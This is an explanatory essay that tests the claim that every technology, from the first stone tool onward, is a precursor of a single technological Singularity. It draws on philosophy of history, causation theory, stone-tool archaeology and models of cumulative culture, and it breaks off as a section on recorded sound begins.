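# Does all technology lead to a single Singularity?

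## The claim that all technology leads to one Singularity

The technological Singularity is a supposed future point at which technological change becomes so fast or so deep that human affairs cannot go on as before. Mathematicians, computer scientists and science-fiction writers have discussed it since the 1950s, mostly as a question about the future. Some writers also apply the idea to the past, claiming that every technology since the first stone tool belongs to one line of descent that ends in the Singularity.

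Miessler (2026), in *There Is Only One Technology*, gives the shortest statement of the idea that technology follows a single line. The technology essayist Daniel Miessler writes that AI "became inevitable" the moment people used plant twine to attach a chipped stone to a stick. He sees flint and tinder as a few steps away from neural implants and uploaded minds. He grants some randomness in which branches people explore first and how far they follow each one, but says "it's all one tree". Part of the idea's appeal is moral, because if nobody ever had an option, nobody chose badly over television, Facebook or the iPhone. Miessler never uses the word Singularity, and he allows that the climb could end, saying it goes on "unless something stops us".

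The fullest version of the claim is two decades older. *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005) divides the history of the universe into six epochs, each created with the information-processing methods of the one before. The first is physics and chemistry, in which the structure of atoms and molecules holds information. The second is biology, in which DNA records what evolution has tried. The third is brains, which evolve through DNA until one species can form abstract models of the world. The fourth is technology, from simple mechanisms to computers, which that species creates using abstract thought and an opposable thumb. The Singularity begins in the fifth, when technology merges with human intelligence. In the sixth, it spreads outward from Earth as intelligence reorganises the matter and energy of the universe for computation.

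Kurzweil's line starts well before the stone axe, and he treats technology as a continuation of biological evolution. He supports the scheme with a chart of milestones that get closer together toward the present. In his account, each stage passes on a way of handling information to the next, so the computer has an obvious place in the line, but the place of the cooking pot is much less obvious.

The claim is also widespread in less formal writing. Manhattan Metric's *The Singularity is Coming*, a post on a software firm's blog, starts with two stones struck together. It notes that a blacksmith needs a hammer, anvil, forge and bellows that someone else had to make first, and that each advance makes the next come sooner. An undated essay titled *Singularity* traces a single line of development from speech through cuneiform, the printing press, the telegraph and the smartphone to AI. It ties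 the Singularity to "technological progress itself" instead of to any one machine, so on this view the Singularity began when humans learned to speak.

### Four senses of "Singularity"

These writers do not all mean the same thing by "Singularity". Histories of the term usually start with *John von Neumann*, an obituary by his fellow mathematician Ulam (1958). Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann about the ever accelerating progress of technology and changes in the way people live, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs as we know them could not continue. Ulam summarizes the conversation in his own words, and does not date it or quote von Neumann. He had also drafted the obituary in a hurry to meet a deadline, as he told the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer in a letter (Ulam, 1957).

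Kurzweil later presents Ulam's words as von Neumann's. Manhattan Metric goes further and credits von Neumann with arguing that the time to the next advance would shrink to zero, a claim that does not appear in Ulam's sentence. The sentence describes acceleration followed by a break in human life, and does not mention intelligent machines. Even "essential singularity" is an odd choice if the point was unlimited growth. In complex analysis, the term refers to a point near which a function comes arbitrarily close to every value, rather than simply growing to infinity. It is unclear whether Ulam meant the term in this technical sense.

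The statistician I. J. Good reasoned in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962) that the hard part was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the latent intelligence of a human baby would then cost many times more, and one with that of a baby Newton only slightly more than that. People could educate such a machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. At that stage, Good expected "an explosive development in science", meaning far faster progress than ever before. He guessed that this would happen in 1978.

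In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) developed this idea into a tighter argument that people still quote. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one again, leading to an "intelligence explosion". The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that people need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. This loop of self-improvement is what the Singularity means in Good's argument, though he does not use the word there.

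Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, shifted the emphasis from the loop to what anyone can know about its results. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge (1993) expected technology to create greater-than-human intelligence through computers that wake up, networks that wake up together with their users, close links between people and machines, or improvements to the human brain. The Singularity is then "a point where our models must be discarded". Vinge thought science-fiction writers had felt it first, as an opaque wall across the future. He also noted that his meaning differed from Ulam's, since von Neumann seemed to be thinking of normal progress, whereas Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the Singularity.

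In mathematics, a singularity can be a point at which a quantity grows past every finite limit. Kurzweil's example is y = 1/x, which equals 10 at x = 0.1 and 1,000 at x = 0.001, and has no value at x = 0. Applied literally to technology, this would mean infinite progress by a finite date. Some growth formulas do produce that result, but ordinary exponential growth never does. Kurzweil uses the mathematical idea as an analogy. He holds that growth rates will look nearly vertical to an unenhanced human but remain finite.

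Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, counted nine meanings of the term in the literature and found that few people, if any, believe in the one about infinite progress. Another meaning, almost the opposite, is the moment of fastest change, after which change slows down. Sandberg also noted that Vinge's essay uses several meanings at once. The essay *Singularity* shifts between meanings too. Its subtitle describes a rate of change that tends to infinity, its text weakens "infinite" to unpredictable change, and it ends with an intelligence explosion.

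Slipping between senses of "Singularity" matters because the senses can conflict. Yudkowsky (2007) sorted Singularity thinking into three schools, which he called accelerating change (Kurzweil), the event horizon (Vinge) and the intelligence explosion (Good). He argued that their modest claims support one another but their strong claims tend to contradict one another. Suppose someone extends the trend in computer chips past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI and uses it to forecast 2099. A strict follower of Vinge must reject the forecast because, on that view, nobody can predict what a superior mind will do. A strict follower of Good must also reject it, because the trend came from human engineers working at human speed. When Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in July 2026 that "we're now, like, in the singularity", ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived*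 (2026) explained the term as AI able to improve itself, which is Good's sense. A person could agree with Altman in that sense and still think the future can be forecast.

### Three meanings of "converge"

The idea that everything leads to one Singularity owes much of its persuasiveness to the word "converge", which is just as ambiguous. *17 Definitions of the Technological Singularity* (Danaylov, 2012) reproduces dictionary senses of "singularity", including a point where all parallel lines meet. That image conflates at least three distinct things.

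Different lines of technology can merge. The telephone, the camera and the music player developed separately until manufacturers combined them in the smartphone. That merger did not require two people to invent the smartphone independently, and it did not end the lines. Small cameras and motion sensors later spread from phones to drones and other products, so lines that had merged separated again.

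Separate inventors can also reach the same result. People in Mesopotamia and Mesoamerica developed writing without any contact between them. Cuneiform and the Maya script never merged, and neither was developing into the other. They fell out of use many centuries apart. Sandberg considers this kind of convergence in whole societies, asking whether great transitions would produce similar or different forms of organisation if they were run again under similar circumstances.

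Different technologies can also approach the same limit. Engineers have spent more than a century improving the steam turbine and the diesel engine, and the same law of thermodynamics caps the share of heat that each can turn into work. They are still different machines and separate inventions.

Pointing to smartphones, or to the many inventions that two people made independently at the same time, therefore does not show that all technology approaches a single end. Each example may support some step in the argument, but that step has to be stated.

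### The argument in five premises

None of the writers above sets the argument out in full. Put together from their separate statements, it has five premises.

1. **Technology builds on itself.** New technologies take parts, methods or knowledge from older ones, as the blacksmith's work depends on an anvil that came from somebody else's forge.
2. **Its lines all connect.** There is one body of technology, Miessler's single tree, and no invention stands outside it.
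3. **The path is fixed.** Once the process starts, the later stages have to come, even if chance affects their order. Vinge gives a reason: each advance in automation confers such a competitive advantage that a law against it merely ensures that someone else gets there first. If the Singularity can happen, he concludes, it will.
4. **Change accelerates toward a date.** Kurzweil holds that the rate at which people replace one fundamental technical approach with another doubles every decade, and the forum LessWrong records 2045 as his year for the Singularity. Vinge said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.
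5. **The end is one event.** The changes arrive together and not field by field. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* describes a usage of this kind, in which every aspect of human life undergoes disruption at the same time.

The conclusion is that every technology, including the stone axe, is a precursor of the Singularity. "Precursor" must mean here that the Singularity needed the technology or drew on it, because a likeness between an axe and an AI system would not make one lead to the other.

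The conclusion depends more on Premise 2 than on Premise 1. Under Premise 1, every technology has ancestors, but the conclusion requires every technology to have descendants, and an invention can draw on a dozen older ones without contributing to any later one. Premise 2 can fill this gap only if it means that every technology, however minor, eventually leads to the same endpoint. A common origin is not enough, because technologies can share ancestors and then diverge, like the branches of a tree.

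The claim also needs premise 5. If the future holds separate upheavals in different fields and decades, the axe may be a precursor of some of them, but there is no single event that it precedes. Kurzweil calls the Singularity a "period", which is consistent with this premise as long as the changes within the period belong together.

Premise 3 is a different case, because one thing can be a precursor of another without a fixed path between them. A person's grandparents are precursors of that person, even though they might never have met. If the Singularity had already happened, we could trace its precursors without asking whether history could have gone differently. Because it has not happened, we need a reason to think that it will, and either a fixed path or the trend in premise 4 would provide one. Good's argument offers another reason that relies on neither premise, since it needs one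 machine good enough at designing machines. But it does not show whether the violin or the fishing net helped bring that machine about.

Acceleration is not essential to every kind of Singularity either. Sandberg describes a "linear takeover" in which human intelligence stays at a constant level X while machine intelligence starts at a level a far below X and grows along a straight line, Y = a + bt. The machines match humans at time t = (X − a)/b and then surpass them. This would still surprise people who notice differences in ability only near their own level. Ulam's sense of the word includes acceleration, and the mathematical sense requires a particularly severe form of it. For someone who means only the arrival of superhuman intelligence, premise 4 is evidence about timing, and the conclusion could hold without it. Miessler's claim that the Singularity is "inevitable" does depend on premise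 3.

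## What it means to call a technology a precursor

The argument's conclusion is that every technology is a precursor of the Singularity, but "precursor" can mean at least three things. A technology may be *necessary* for a later one, which could not have existed without it. It may have *contributed*, meaning the makers of the later one took parts, methods or knowledge from it, directly or through other technologies, though they might have managed some other way. Or it may merely *resemble* the later one and come first.

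A cause can contribute to an outcome without being necessary for it. *The Intransitivity of Causation Revealed in Equations and Graphs* (Hitchcock, 2001) describes a trainee assassin whose supervisor stands ready to shoot if the trainee loses his nerve. The trainee fires, and his shot causes the victim's death, even though the victim would have died without it. Many inventions have a similar backup, such as a rival inventor or a substitute material.

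Stone flaking, which means striking one stone with another to break off sharp pieces, resembles microchip manufacture in some ways. Flint is mostly silicon dioxide, and manufacturers refine the silicon in chips from quartz, the same compound. Both crafts also shape a piece by removing material from it. These similarities would exist even if stone flaking had died out a million years ago without anyone learning from it, so they don't show that one technology led to the other.

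An earlier technology contributes to a later one only if some route connects them. Chip engineers don't use hammerstones, so a route from hammerstones to chips would have to run through many intermediate crafts. Stone edges would have helped people work wood and hide, and those materials would have gone into later tools and workshops. This is plausible, and archaeologists can check parts of it.

It is harder to show that a precursor was necessary. Today's microchips, with their actual designers, would almost certainly not exist if nobody had ever flaked stone, but the same is true of any ancient drought that changed who met whom. The stronger claim, that no toolmaking species could reach microchips without flaking stone, requires ruling out every other route, including those that start with shell, bone or bamboo.

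### Leonardo and the precursor stage

Kurzweil (2004), in *Kurzweil's Rules of Invention*, uses the word more narrowly, for the first of seven stages in the life of a technology: precursor, invention, development, maturity, false pretenders, obsolescence and antiquity. In the precursor stage, the enabling factors are in place and visionaries may describe the technology, but nobody has yet made it work. In an excerpt from his book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, reposted by orsenthil (2003) in *The Life Cycle of Technology*, he writes that the "prerequisites" exist at this stage. His example in both places is Leonardo da Vinci, who drew flying machines but did not invent the airplane.

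Kurzweil's precursor stage is the period when a technology's components exist but nobody has put them together. The hand axe does not belong to the precursor stage of AI, because people made hand axes long before anyone had semiconductors, electrical power or formal logic.

Leonardo is an awkward example because he did not have the pieces either. Most of his aircraft designs had flapping wings powered by the pilot's muscles. Peter Jakab, a curator at the Smithsonian's National Air and Space Museum, explains in an exhibition brochure from Fondazione Bracco that human muscles are too weak for this. Leonardo's "aerial screw" needed four men turning a crank, who together could sustain roughly half a horsepower. *From Sketch to Sky* (Chenault, 2026) compares the screw with Igor Sikorsky's first helicopter, which had a 75-horsepower engine.

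Leonardo probably did not contribute much to the airplane. His notebooks were in private hands for centuries, and scholars began to publish them only after 1800. The Washington Times (2013) reports that others had independently reached the same ideas by the time his notebook on bird flight resurfaced. The Wright brothers learned about animal flight from a book by the physiologist Étienne-Jules Marey. Leonardo had watched birds too, so his notes would resemble the Wrights' work even without influencing it.

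In 2022, engineers at the University of Maryland tested a drone that used the aerial screw from Leonardo's sketch in place of ordinary rotors. The sketch resembles Sikorsky's helicopter, but it contributed to the drone's design.

Kurzweil also calls the harpsichord the precursor of the piano, and this connection is well supported. Musicians disliked that the harpsichord could not vary its loudness, so Bartolomeo Cristofori built an instrument that could, and called it a "harpsichord with soft and loud". Kurzweil uses the word in the same way for the phonautograph, a device that traced sound vibrations before Edison's phonograph could play them back.

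### Descriptions that depend on hindsight

The philosopher Arthur Danto used the term "narrative sentences" for sentences that refer to at least two events at different times but describe only the earlier one. The usual example is "The Thirty Years War began in 1618," since nobody in 1618 could have known how long the war would last. Danto imagined an Ideal Chronicler who records everything at the moment it happens, including what people are thinking. Even this chronicler could not have written that sentence in 1618, as van den Akker explains in *Knowledge and Narrative*.

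Van den Akker lists "anticipates" and "gave rise to" among the expressions that mark a narrative sentence, and "was a precursor of" works the same way. "The hand axe was a precursor of AI" describes the hand axe but also refers to AI. The sentence is true if the hand axe contributed to AI. *What did Danto show?* distinguishes two reasons why nobody could have known this at the time of the hand axe: the outcome was still open, and people lacked the concepts to describe it.

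The sentence also does not imply that the hand axe had an aim. In another of Danto's examples, a man named Jones plants a rose that later wins a prize. We can then say that Jones was planting a prize-winning rose, but the prize changes nothing about what happened in the flower bed. Van den Akker accepts a related maxim from the historian Quentin Skinner that we cannot say people meant something if they could never have accepted it as a correct description of what they meant. A toolmaker might have agreed that he was making something to cut with, but he could not have agreed that he was working toward computers.

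None of this makes the sentence suspect. *What did Danto show?* points out that biologists make similar statements. When a population splits, nobody can tell until many generations later whether a new species has begun to form. A biologist who then says that one began to form at the split is making an ordinary causal claim.

Haddock stresses in *Danto's Dialectic* that a narrative sentence is true only if the later event takes place. AI exists, but the Singularity, in most senses of the word, has not happened. "The hand axe was a precursor of the Singularity" is therefore partly a forecast, although it is phrased as a statement about the past. A list of precursors cannot support that forecast, because its items are precursors only if the forecast comes true.

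Danto hoped to prove the stronger claim that nobody can know where history as a whole is heading. Haddock finds a gap in the proof. To describe an event by its consequences, a historian has to know what came after it, but does not have to live after it, because someone with a reliable forecast would also know. Danto's argument therefore does not refute believers in a Singularity, but they still need separate evidence for their forecast.

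### Canguilhem's warning

Georges Canguilhem, a French philosopher and historian of science, wanted historians to stop looking for precursors. In *A Vital Rationalist*, he borrows the phrase "the precursor virus" to describe this habit. One of his examples is Aristarchus of Samos, the ancient Greek astronomer who proposed that the Earth goes around the Sun. Copernicus cited Aristarchus, but Canguilhem refuses to call Aristarchus a precursor of Copernicus, because Copernicus was building a complete system in which moving the center changed the dimensions of the universe. For Canguilhem, one researcher can be another's precursor only if both asked the same questions for the same reasons, using the same concepts from the same systems.

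*Narrative Explanation* quotes the philosopher Noël Carroll on the same two astronomers. He requires less, only that a line of influence connects the earlier event to the later one and that the earlier event was necessary, in the circumstances, for the later one.

Canguilhem's test is too strict for technology. Cristofori was solving a problem that harpsichord makers had left unsolved, but he still built on their instrument. People can also adopt a tool without knowing why it was made, which is much harder to do with a scientific concept. But the warning holds for cases like Leonardo's, where there is little more than a resemblance. Canguilhem also quotes the historian Alexandre Koyré, who observed that nobody has ever regarded himself as someone else's forerunner, and that seeing people this way prevents us from understanding them. A historian who treats the hand axe as an early step toward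 computing will focus on the planning that went into making it and overlook its use in butchery.

### One past, many futures

If the hand axe is a precursor of AI because it contributed to later toolmaking, it is a precursor of dentistry and nuclear weapons for the same reason. It is also a precursor of every future that may still happen, including one in which technology levels off for a thousand years and one in which a war destroys industry. A survivor of that war could write a history that leads step by step from the first sharpened stone to the last bomb, and its early chapters could be the same as those in a history of the Singularity.

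Learning that people once made hand axes does not change the odds between a future with a Singularity and one in which technology levels off. Evidence favors one future over another only if it is more probable given that future. Both futures follow from our actual past, which includes hand axes, so the probability that people made them is 1 in either case. A pattern in how technology has changed could still favor one future, unlike the mere fact that later technology descended from earlier technology.

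Whether a technology belongs to the main line of development or to a side branch depends on the endpoint the writer has chosen. Dentistry is a side branch if the endpoint is the Singularity, but a historian of dentistry could treat computing as a side branch that gave dentists digital X-rays.

### Whether causes pass down long chains

Even the modest claim that the hand axe contributed to AI relies on a very long chain of causes. Philosophers call causation *transitive* if, whenever a causes b and b causes c, a also causes c. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) notes that historians reason this way when they trace a major event back through several links. David Lewis built transitivity into his theory by defining a cause as any event connected to the effect by a chain in which each event would not have happened without the one before it.

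Hitchcock discusses two standard counterexamples. In one, a boulder rolls toward a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. Without the boulder he would not have ducked, and if he had not ducked he would have died, but it sounds wrong to say that the boulder caused him to survive. In the other, a dog bites a terrorist's right hand, so he presses the detonator with his left. The bite caused him to use his left hand, and pressing the detonator with that hand caused the explosion, but the bite did not.

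The same thing can happen with tools. Suppose a shortage of flint leads a group to make its blades from obsidian, and the group then cuts hides with them. The shortage explains the obsidian blades and the blades explain the cut hides, but the shortage did not cause anyone to cut hides, because it only changed which stone they used.

Lewis defended transitivity. He thought people reject the boulder as a cause because they are thinking about what boulders generally do to hikers, not about this particular case. Hitchcock accepts the counterexamples, but he thinks that in most causation the final event depends on the first one directly as well as on the one in between. Halpern, a computer scientist, has worked out conditions that guarantee transitivity. The first event in a long chain can therefore cause the last, but on Hitchcock's view a historian who has confirmed every link still has to ask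 whether the first event made a difference to the last.

Nobody can test that directly for the hand axe and AI. If Lewis is right, the extra test is unnecessary, but then being a cause means very little. His theory counts a huge number of events as causes, including many that nobody would think to mention, so an ancient drought may be as much a cause of the microchip as the hand axe is.

### Tendency without purpose

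A defender of the claim can accept most of this and reply that technology can lead to an outcome without having a purpose. In *The Technium*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly says that technology wants things, but describes these wants as "not deliberations, but rather tendencies". *The future of AI is already written*, an essay by the AI company Mechanize, compares humanity to a stream flowing into a valley. It argues that physical constraints and economic incentives have already fixed roughly which technologies people will develop and in what order.

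This is a good reply because it makes the toolmaker's intentions irrelevant and could also let us say which of several possible futures a technology is a precursor to. Similarly, a spring may supply both a village well and the sea, but someone who knows the terrain can say where most of the water will go.

We trust the prediction about the river because gravity acts on the water at every point and because we have maps of the land ahead. From gravity alone, we can conclude only that water runs downhill. Some of it collects in lakes, and the Okavango River in southern Africa spreads out into the Kalahari, where most of its water evaporates without reaching the sea. Likewise, evidence that each technology makes the next one easier would not be enough to show where technological development ends.

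A defender of the reply would have to identify a pressure that acts at every stage, from stone tools to software, and show that it usually outweighs bans, lost skills and lack of interest. They would also have to describe the destination precisely enough that historical evidence could prove the description wrong, and explain why societies could not settle permanently at an earlier level. Independent inventions matter so much to this debate because the reply would be stronger if societies with separate histories developed in the same way.

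Even a real tendency might not lead to a single end. A review of Kelly's book *What Technology Wants* in American Scientist lists its main claims, including that technology is a coherent whole, that the sequence of its forms is inevitable, and that it grows more complex and diverse. The reviewer is not convinced by any of them. If technology does tend toward greater diversity, it seems to branch into many forms rather than converge on one.

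## Stone tools and the start of cumulative technology

The argument's first premise is that technology builds on itself, and writers who trace the Singularity back to the first stone tool assume that it always has. Stone tools offer the best test of that assumption because they survive where wood, hide and fibre rot, and because hominins (humans and their extinct relatives on our side of the split from chimpanzees) have made them for more than three million years.

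### Three million years of flaking

The oldest known stone tools come from Lomekwi 3, a site in Kenya about 3.3 million years old. *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture* (Key, 2026) describes large, sharp-edged flakes from the site, along with pounding tools that hominins may have used to get at food. The Oldowan tradition, in which toolmakers held a stone core and struck flakes off it with another stone, appears at Nyayanga, also in Kenya, about 2.9 million years ago. The Acheulean follows about 1.75 million years ago. Its best-known product is the hand axe, a long core flaked on both faces to produce a cutting edge.

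Recent excavations suggest that the Oldowan changed very little for long periods. *Early Oldowan technology thrived during Pliocene environmental change in the Turkana Basin* (Braun, Palcu Rolier and colleagues, 2025) reports tools from three layers at Namorotukunan in Kenya, dated to 2.75, 2.58 and 2.44 million years ago. Over these 300,000 years the region became drier and its environment less stable, but the toolmakers kept selecting particular kinds of rock and flaking them in much the same way, apparently adding almost nothing to the craft.

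The hand axe lasted even longer, for well over a million years. Archaeologists are still finding more of them, and *Acheulean Hand Axes Found in Kalahari Desert* (Saraceni, 2026) describes close to 100 from Botswana's Okwa Valley. While people were making hand axes, they added only a handful of other technologies in a million years. Key lists bone tools by 1.5 million years ago, barbed bone points by 800,000, definite use of fire by 780,000, and wooden spears and digging sticks by 400,000.

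Paige (2022), in *The Evolution of Stone Tool Traditions*, measured variety by counting the kinds of stone tools and cores in 1,195 collections from around the world. A collection from 'Ubeidiya in Israel, about 1.25 million years old, contains eight kinds. The next collection in the sample with more than eight is from Cartwright's site in Kenya, about 500,000 years ago, which has twelve. The highest count is seventeen, at Twin Rivers in Zambia about 200,000 years ago. The lack of a higher count in the past 12,000 years is less informative than the plateau after 'Ubeidiya, because people had by then begun to innovate in pottery, metal and farming.

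### One first tool, or many

Sharp stone flakes can form without anyone intending to make them. *Flake production* (Proffitt, de Sousa Medeiros and colleagues, 2025) reports that wild yellow-breasted capuchin monkeys in Brazil accidentally knock off sharp-edged flakes when they crack nuts with stones. These flakes are like those that archaeologists associate with early hominins.

Recognising that a flake is useful seems to be harder than making one. In *Experimental investigation of orangutans' lithic percussive and sharp stone tool behaviours*, captive orangutans struck stones without being shown how, and twice broke off sharp pieces. One orangutan also used a flake made by a human to cut into a puzzle box. The researchers suggest that making a sharp piece and then cutting with it may take an upbringing among humans. Bandini, Motes-Rodrigo and colleagues (2021) tested eleven chimpanzees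 in *Naïve, unenculturated chimpanzees fail to make and use flaked stone tools*, and none of them managed it.

Early hominins may therefore have had everything they needed to flake stone long before anyone did it on purpose. Key mentions a proposal that they first used stones they found already sharp. If so, several groups could have invented flaking separately. As many as 15 hominin species lived at some point during the Oldowan, and excavators at Nyayanga found teeth of *Paranthropus*, an extinct, heavy-jawed relative of ours. If *Paranthropus* made the tools there, some of the earliest toolmakers were not our ancestors. *Subspheroids in the lithic assemblage of Barranco León (Spain)* points out that the tools from Lomekwi also differ significantly from Oldowan ones.

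The main evidence for a single tradition comes from the dates of sites. In *A continuous record of early human stone tool production*, Key, Williams and colleagues (2025) found four gaps, of roughly 90,000 to 180,000 years each, among the 91 reliably dated Oldowan sites in Africa. They tested whether each gap was surprisingly long given the spacing of the sites before or after it. No gap was significant at the usual 5 percent level, though the closest result was about 7 percent. They infer that hominins in Africa made stone tools continuously from 3.3 to 1.5 million years ago, most likely as one braided tradition passed down the generations.

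However, continuous production of stone tools does not show that the skill was passed down without a break. The tests compared each gap with only five or ten neighbouring sites, so they would have detected only a very long gap. If a group had forgotten how to flake stone and reinvented it a thousand years later, the dates would look the same. Key and colleagues accept that their result does not rule out routine loss and reinvention.

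Similarity between tools cannot settle the matter either. Paige examined stone tools from Arizona, where other evidence shows that Ancestral Puebloan people migrated south around 1200 to 1300. The migrants' tools were at least as similar to their new neighbours' tools as to their ancestors'. If similarity is a poor guide to descent over a century or two, it cannot show that toolmakers at one Oldowan site inherited their methods from those at a site hundreds of thousands of years older.

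Premise 1 can still be true if toolmaking had several origins, since each tradition could have built on its own earlier tools. But the idea that all tools descend from a single first tool has little support.

### When knowledge began to accumulate

*Cumulative culture* is knowledge that people pass on and add to until no one person could have invented the result. Researchers often compare it to a ratchet, because each generation starts from what the last one achieved. Definitions vary, and Paige distinguishes a core definition, which requires only that animals improve a behaviour and pass the improvement on, from an extended one. Some animals meet the core definition by refining their migration routes over generations. Even bumblebees can learn from one another a behaviour too complex for one bee to work out alone, according to *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate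 alone*.

The extended definition also requires many dependent steps, traditions that branch apart, and people who combine ideas from different branches. Paige explains it with recipes. Unleavened bread needs flour, water and heat. To make a soufflé, a cook has to separate the eggs, whip air into the whites and fold them into a base without losing the air. A cook can add to either recipe, but a beginner can go wrong in many more ways with the soufflé, so it depends more on other people's experience. The argument for a Singularity needs this kind of accumulation, because improvements like shortening a migration route don't lead to computers.

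In *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity* (2024), Paige and Perreault tried to date the origin of cumulative culture by counting the different techniques used to make stone tools. They read published descriptions of toolmaking sequences and recorded which of 33 techniques, or "procedural units", each sequence included. The list, described in *A Dataset Describing the Manufacturing of Stone Tools Over 3 Million Years* (2023), includes striking with a hard hammer, turning the core, preparing the edge before a blow and heating the stone so that it flakes better. Turning the core twenty times counted as one technique. The analysis covered 62 sequences from 57 sites, according to ScienceAlert's *a critical boom in technology*.

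Paige and Perreault used several baselines to estimate how high a count could get without cumulative culture. One was the technology of other primates. In Paige's earlier thesis, chimpanzees that crack nuts with a hammer and anvil score two, and those that make brush-tipped sticks for catching termites score six. Another came from people with no experience of flaking stone. A third came from an experiment in which the toolmaker chose each striking point at random from the workable ones, with no finished tool in mind. This produced objects that looked like hand axes, and the longest sequence scored five in the thesis.

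According to Arizona State University's *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024), the baselines ranged from one to six steps, and tools older than 1.8 million years stayed within that range. Between 1.8 million and 600,000 years ago, sequences had four to seven steps, barely exceeding that range. Later sequences had five to 18 steps. Paige and Perreault conclude that hominins relied on cumulative culture by at least 600,000 years ago, possibly before the ancestors of Neanderthals and modern humans separated.

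The date depends partly on the threshold chosen. Paige's thesis used an earlier set of 56 sequences and emphasised a seven-step sequence from about 1.8 million years ago, just above the chimpanzees' six. Paige concluded that hominins of that time either had cumulative culture in the extended sense or lived in a way that strongly favoured its evolution. The later paper gives more weight to the point at which complexity clearly exceeds the baselines.

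The uneven survival of sites is another problem. Only 12 of the 56 sequences in the thesis were older than about 770,000 years, so the larger recent sample was more likely to include rare, complicated techniques. When Paige reduced the number of recent sites to match the older record, the last million years remained the most likely time for a shift to faster accumulation, but the range of plausible dates spanned almost the whole 3.3 million years. The 2023 dataset also has no sites from Asia, South America or West Africa.

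A low count also does not prove that cumulative culture was absent. Hominins may have learned simple stone techniques from one another while building up more elaborate knowledge of plants, hunting or woodworking that left no trace. The result is therefore better read as the latest date by which cumulative culture began than as the date it began.

Other evidence fits a late date. In *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture*, Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes (2014) measure complexity by how deeply actions are nested within other actions. Removing a flake took four nested levels in the Oldowan and six in the late Acheulean, when toolmakers began preparing the edge first. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* also places the earliest cumulative culture in the Middle Pleistocene, partly because of hafting, the attachment of stone blades to handles.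 People had to prepare the stone, the handle and often an adhesive separately before joining them.

Miessler's single line of technology starts with a hafted tool, a chipped stone tied to a stick. On current evidence, hafting was invented more than two million years after the tools at Lomekwi were made. It is a good place to start a story about technology that builds on itself, but starting there leaves out most of the time in which hominins made tools.

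### How a society can lose a skill

Knowledge can also disappear. Rising seas cut Tasmania off from mainland Australia around 12,000 years ago. Henrich (2004) argues in *Demography and Cultural Evolution* that Tasmanian societies lost valuable skills and technologies over the following millennia because their population was small and isolated.

In Henrich's model, everyone in a new generation tries to copy the most skilled person of the previous generation. Most copies are worse than the original, but copying errors vary, so occasionally one is better. A larger population makes more attempts, so it is more likely to produce an improvement, which the next generation then copies, and the skill advances. In a small population, even the best copy is usually worse than the original, so the skill gradually declines.

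The model can be written as a formula. Let α be how far the most common copy falls below the best performer, β how widely the copies scatter, and N the number of learners. If the errors follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided curve with a long tail on the side of improvement, the expected change in the best performance per generation is

−α + β(ln N + 0.577).

The first term is the loss from imperfect copying and the second is the gain from having many attempts. The two balance when N = e^(α/β − 0.577). Suppose α is five times β for an easy skill, such as making a simple spear, and seven times β for a harder one, such as making a fitted garment. The easy skill needs about 83 learners to survive and the harder one about 616. A group of 300 would keep improving its spears while its garments got worse. If the sea split a population of 1,000 into isolated groups of about 300, people could lose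 the harder skill without becoming less intelligent or hard-working.

Richerson, Boyd and Bettinger (2009), in *Cultural Innovations and Demographic Change*, call this the "Tasmanian effect". Accumulation would then depend on how many people can learn from one another, so a skill that is safe in a large, connected population could disappear after a migration, an epidemic or a change in sea level.

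Critics dispute both the model and the history. *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography* describes Bentley and O'Brien's objection that the results may depend on two strong assumptions, about how skill is distributed and whom people copy. The distribution matters because increasing the number of learners from 100 to 10,000 raises the expected best result by about 3.6 standard deviations if skill follows a Gumbel distribution, but by only about 1.3 if it follows a normal distribution. Whom people copy matters because a rare improvement helps the next generation only if people notice it and copy it. If they learn from a parent or whoever is nearby, a brilliant toolmaker elsewhere on the island may make little difference.

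Some small populations maintain highly complex technologies, as the anthropologist Dwight Read has argued. *Population thinking and natural selection in dual-inheritance theory* notes this evidence and Henrich's reply to it, and mentions rival explanations for what happened in Tasmania, including chance and sensible decisions to abandon a practice. Someone who no longer needs a tool may stop making it even though plenty of people could teach the skill.

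*Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* cites a review of the archaeological record that found no general decline in Tasmania after its isolation. Tasmanians did lose simple bone tools, but they made stone tools, clothes and canoes, which were more complex. In the paper's own experiment, people made paper planes after seeing the work of one, two or four others. Flight distances improved over the generations only when people saw one other person's plane, perhaps because several designs were too much to keep in mind. This is a good reason not to assume that having more people to copy always helps, but a small experiment with paper planes is weak evidence about an island's population over thousands of years.

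The disappearance of bone tools is therefore much better established than Henrich's explanation for it. A local loss like this shows that later generations do not automatically inherit everything earlier ones knew. It does not refute premise 1 for humanity as a whole, because another society may keep the skill or invent it again.

The Singularity argument loses little if its defenders leave out the early Stone Age, because computers and nearly everything people used to develop them date from the past 600,000 years, for which the evidence of accumulation is good. But the defenders can then no longer cite the whole history of tools as evidence of a pressure that acts at every stage. By Paige and Perreault's dates, hominins flaked stone for about 2.7 million years, more than four-fifths of the record, before their tools clearly required cumulative culture.

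## From phonograph to iPod: a series examined

Recorded sound has a much shorter history than stone tools, and its inventors left notebooks, patents and lectures that explain where they got their ideas. Writers often describe this history as steady progress. A timeline by IEEE Transmitter (2016), a website of the engineers' association IEEE, runs from the phonograph through the gramophone, vinyl, cassettes, CDs and MP3s to streaming, and treats the gramophone as the phonograph with "a couple tweaks". Some of its dates are wrong, such as 1983 for the cassette, which is twenty years late, but most versions of the story list much the same devices in the same order.

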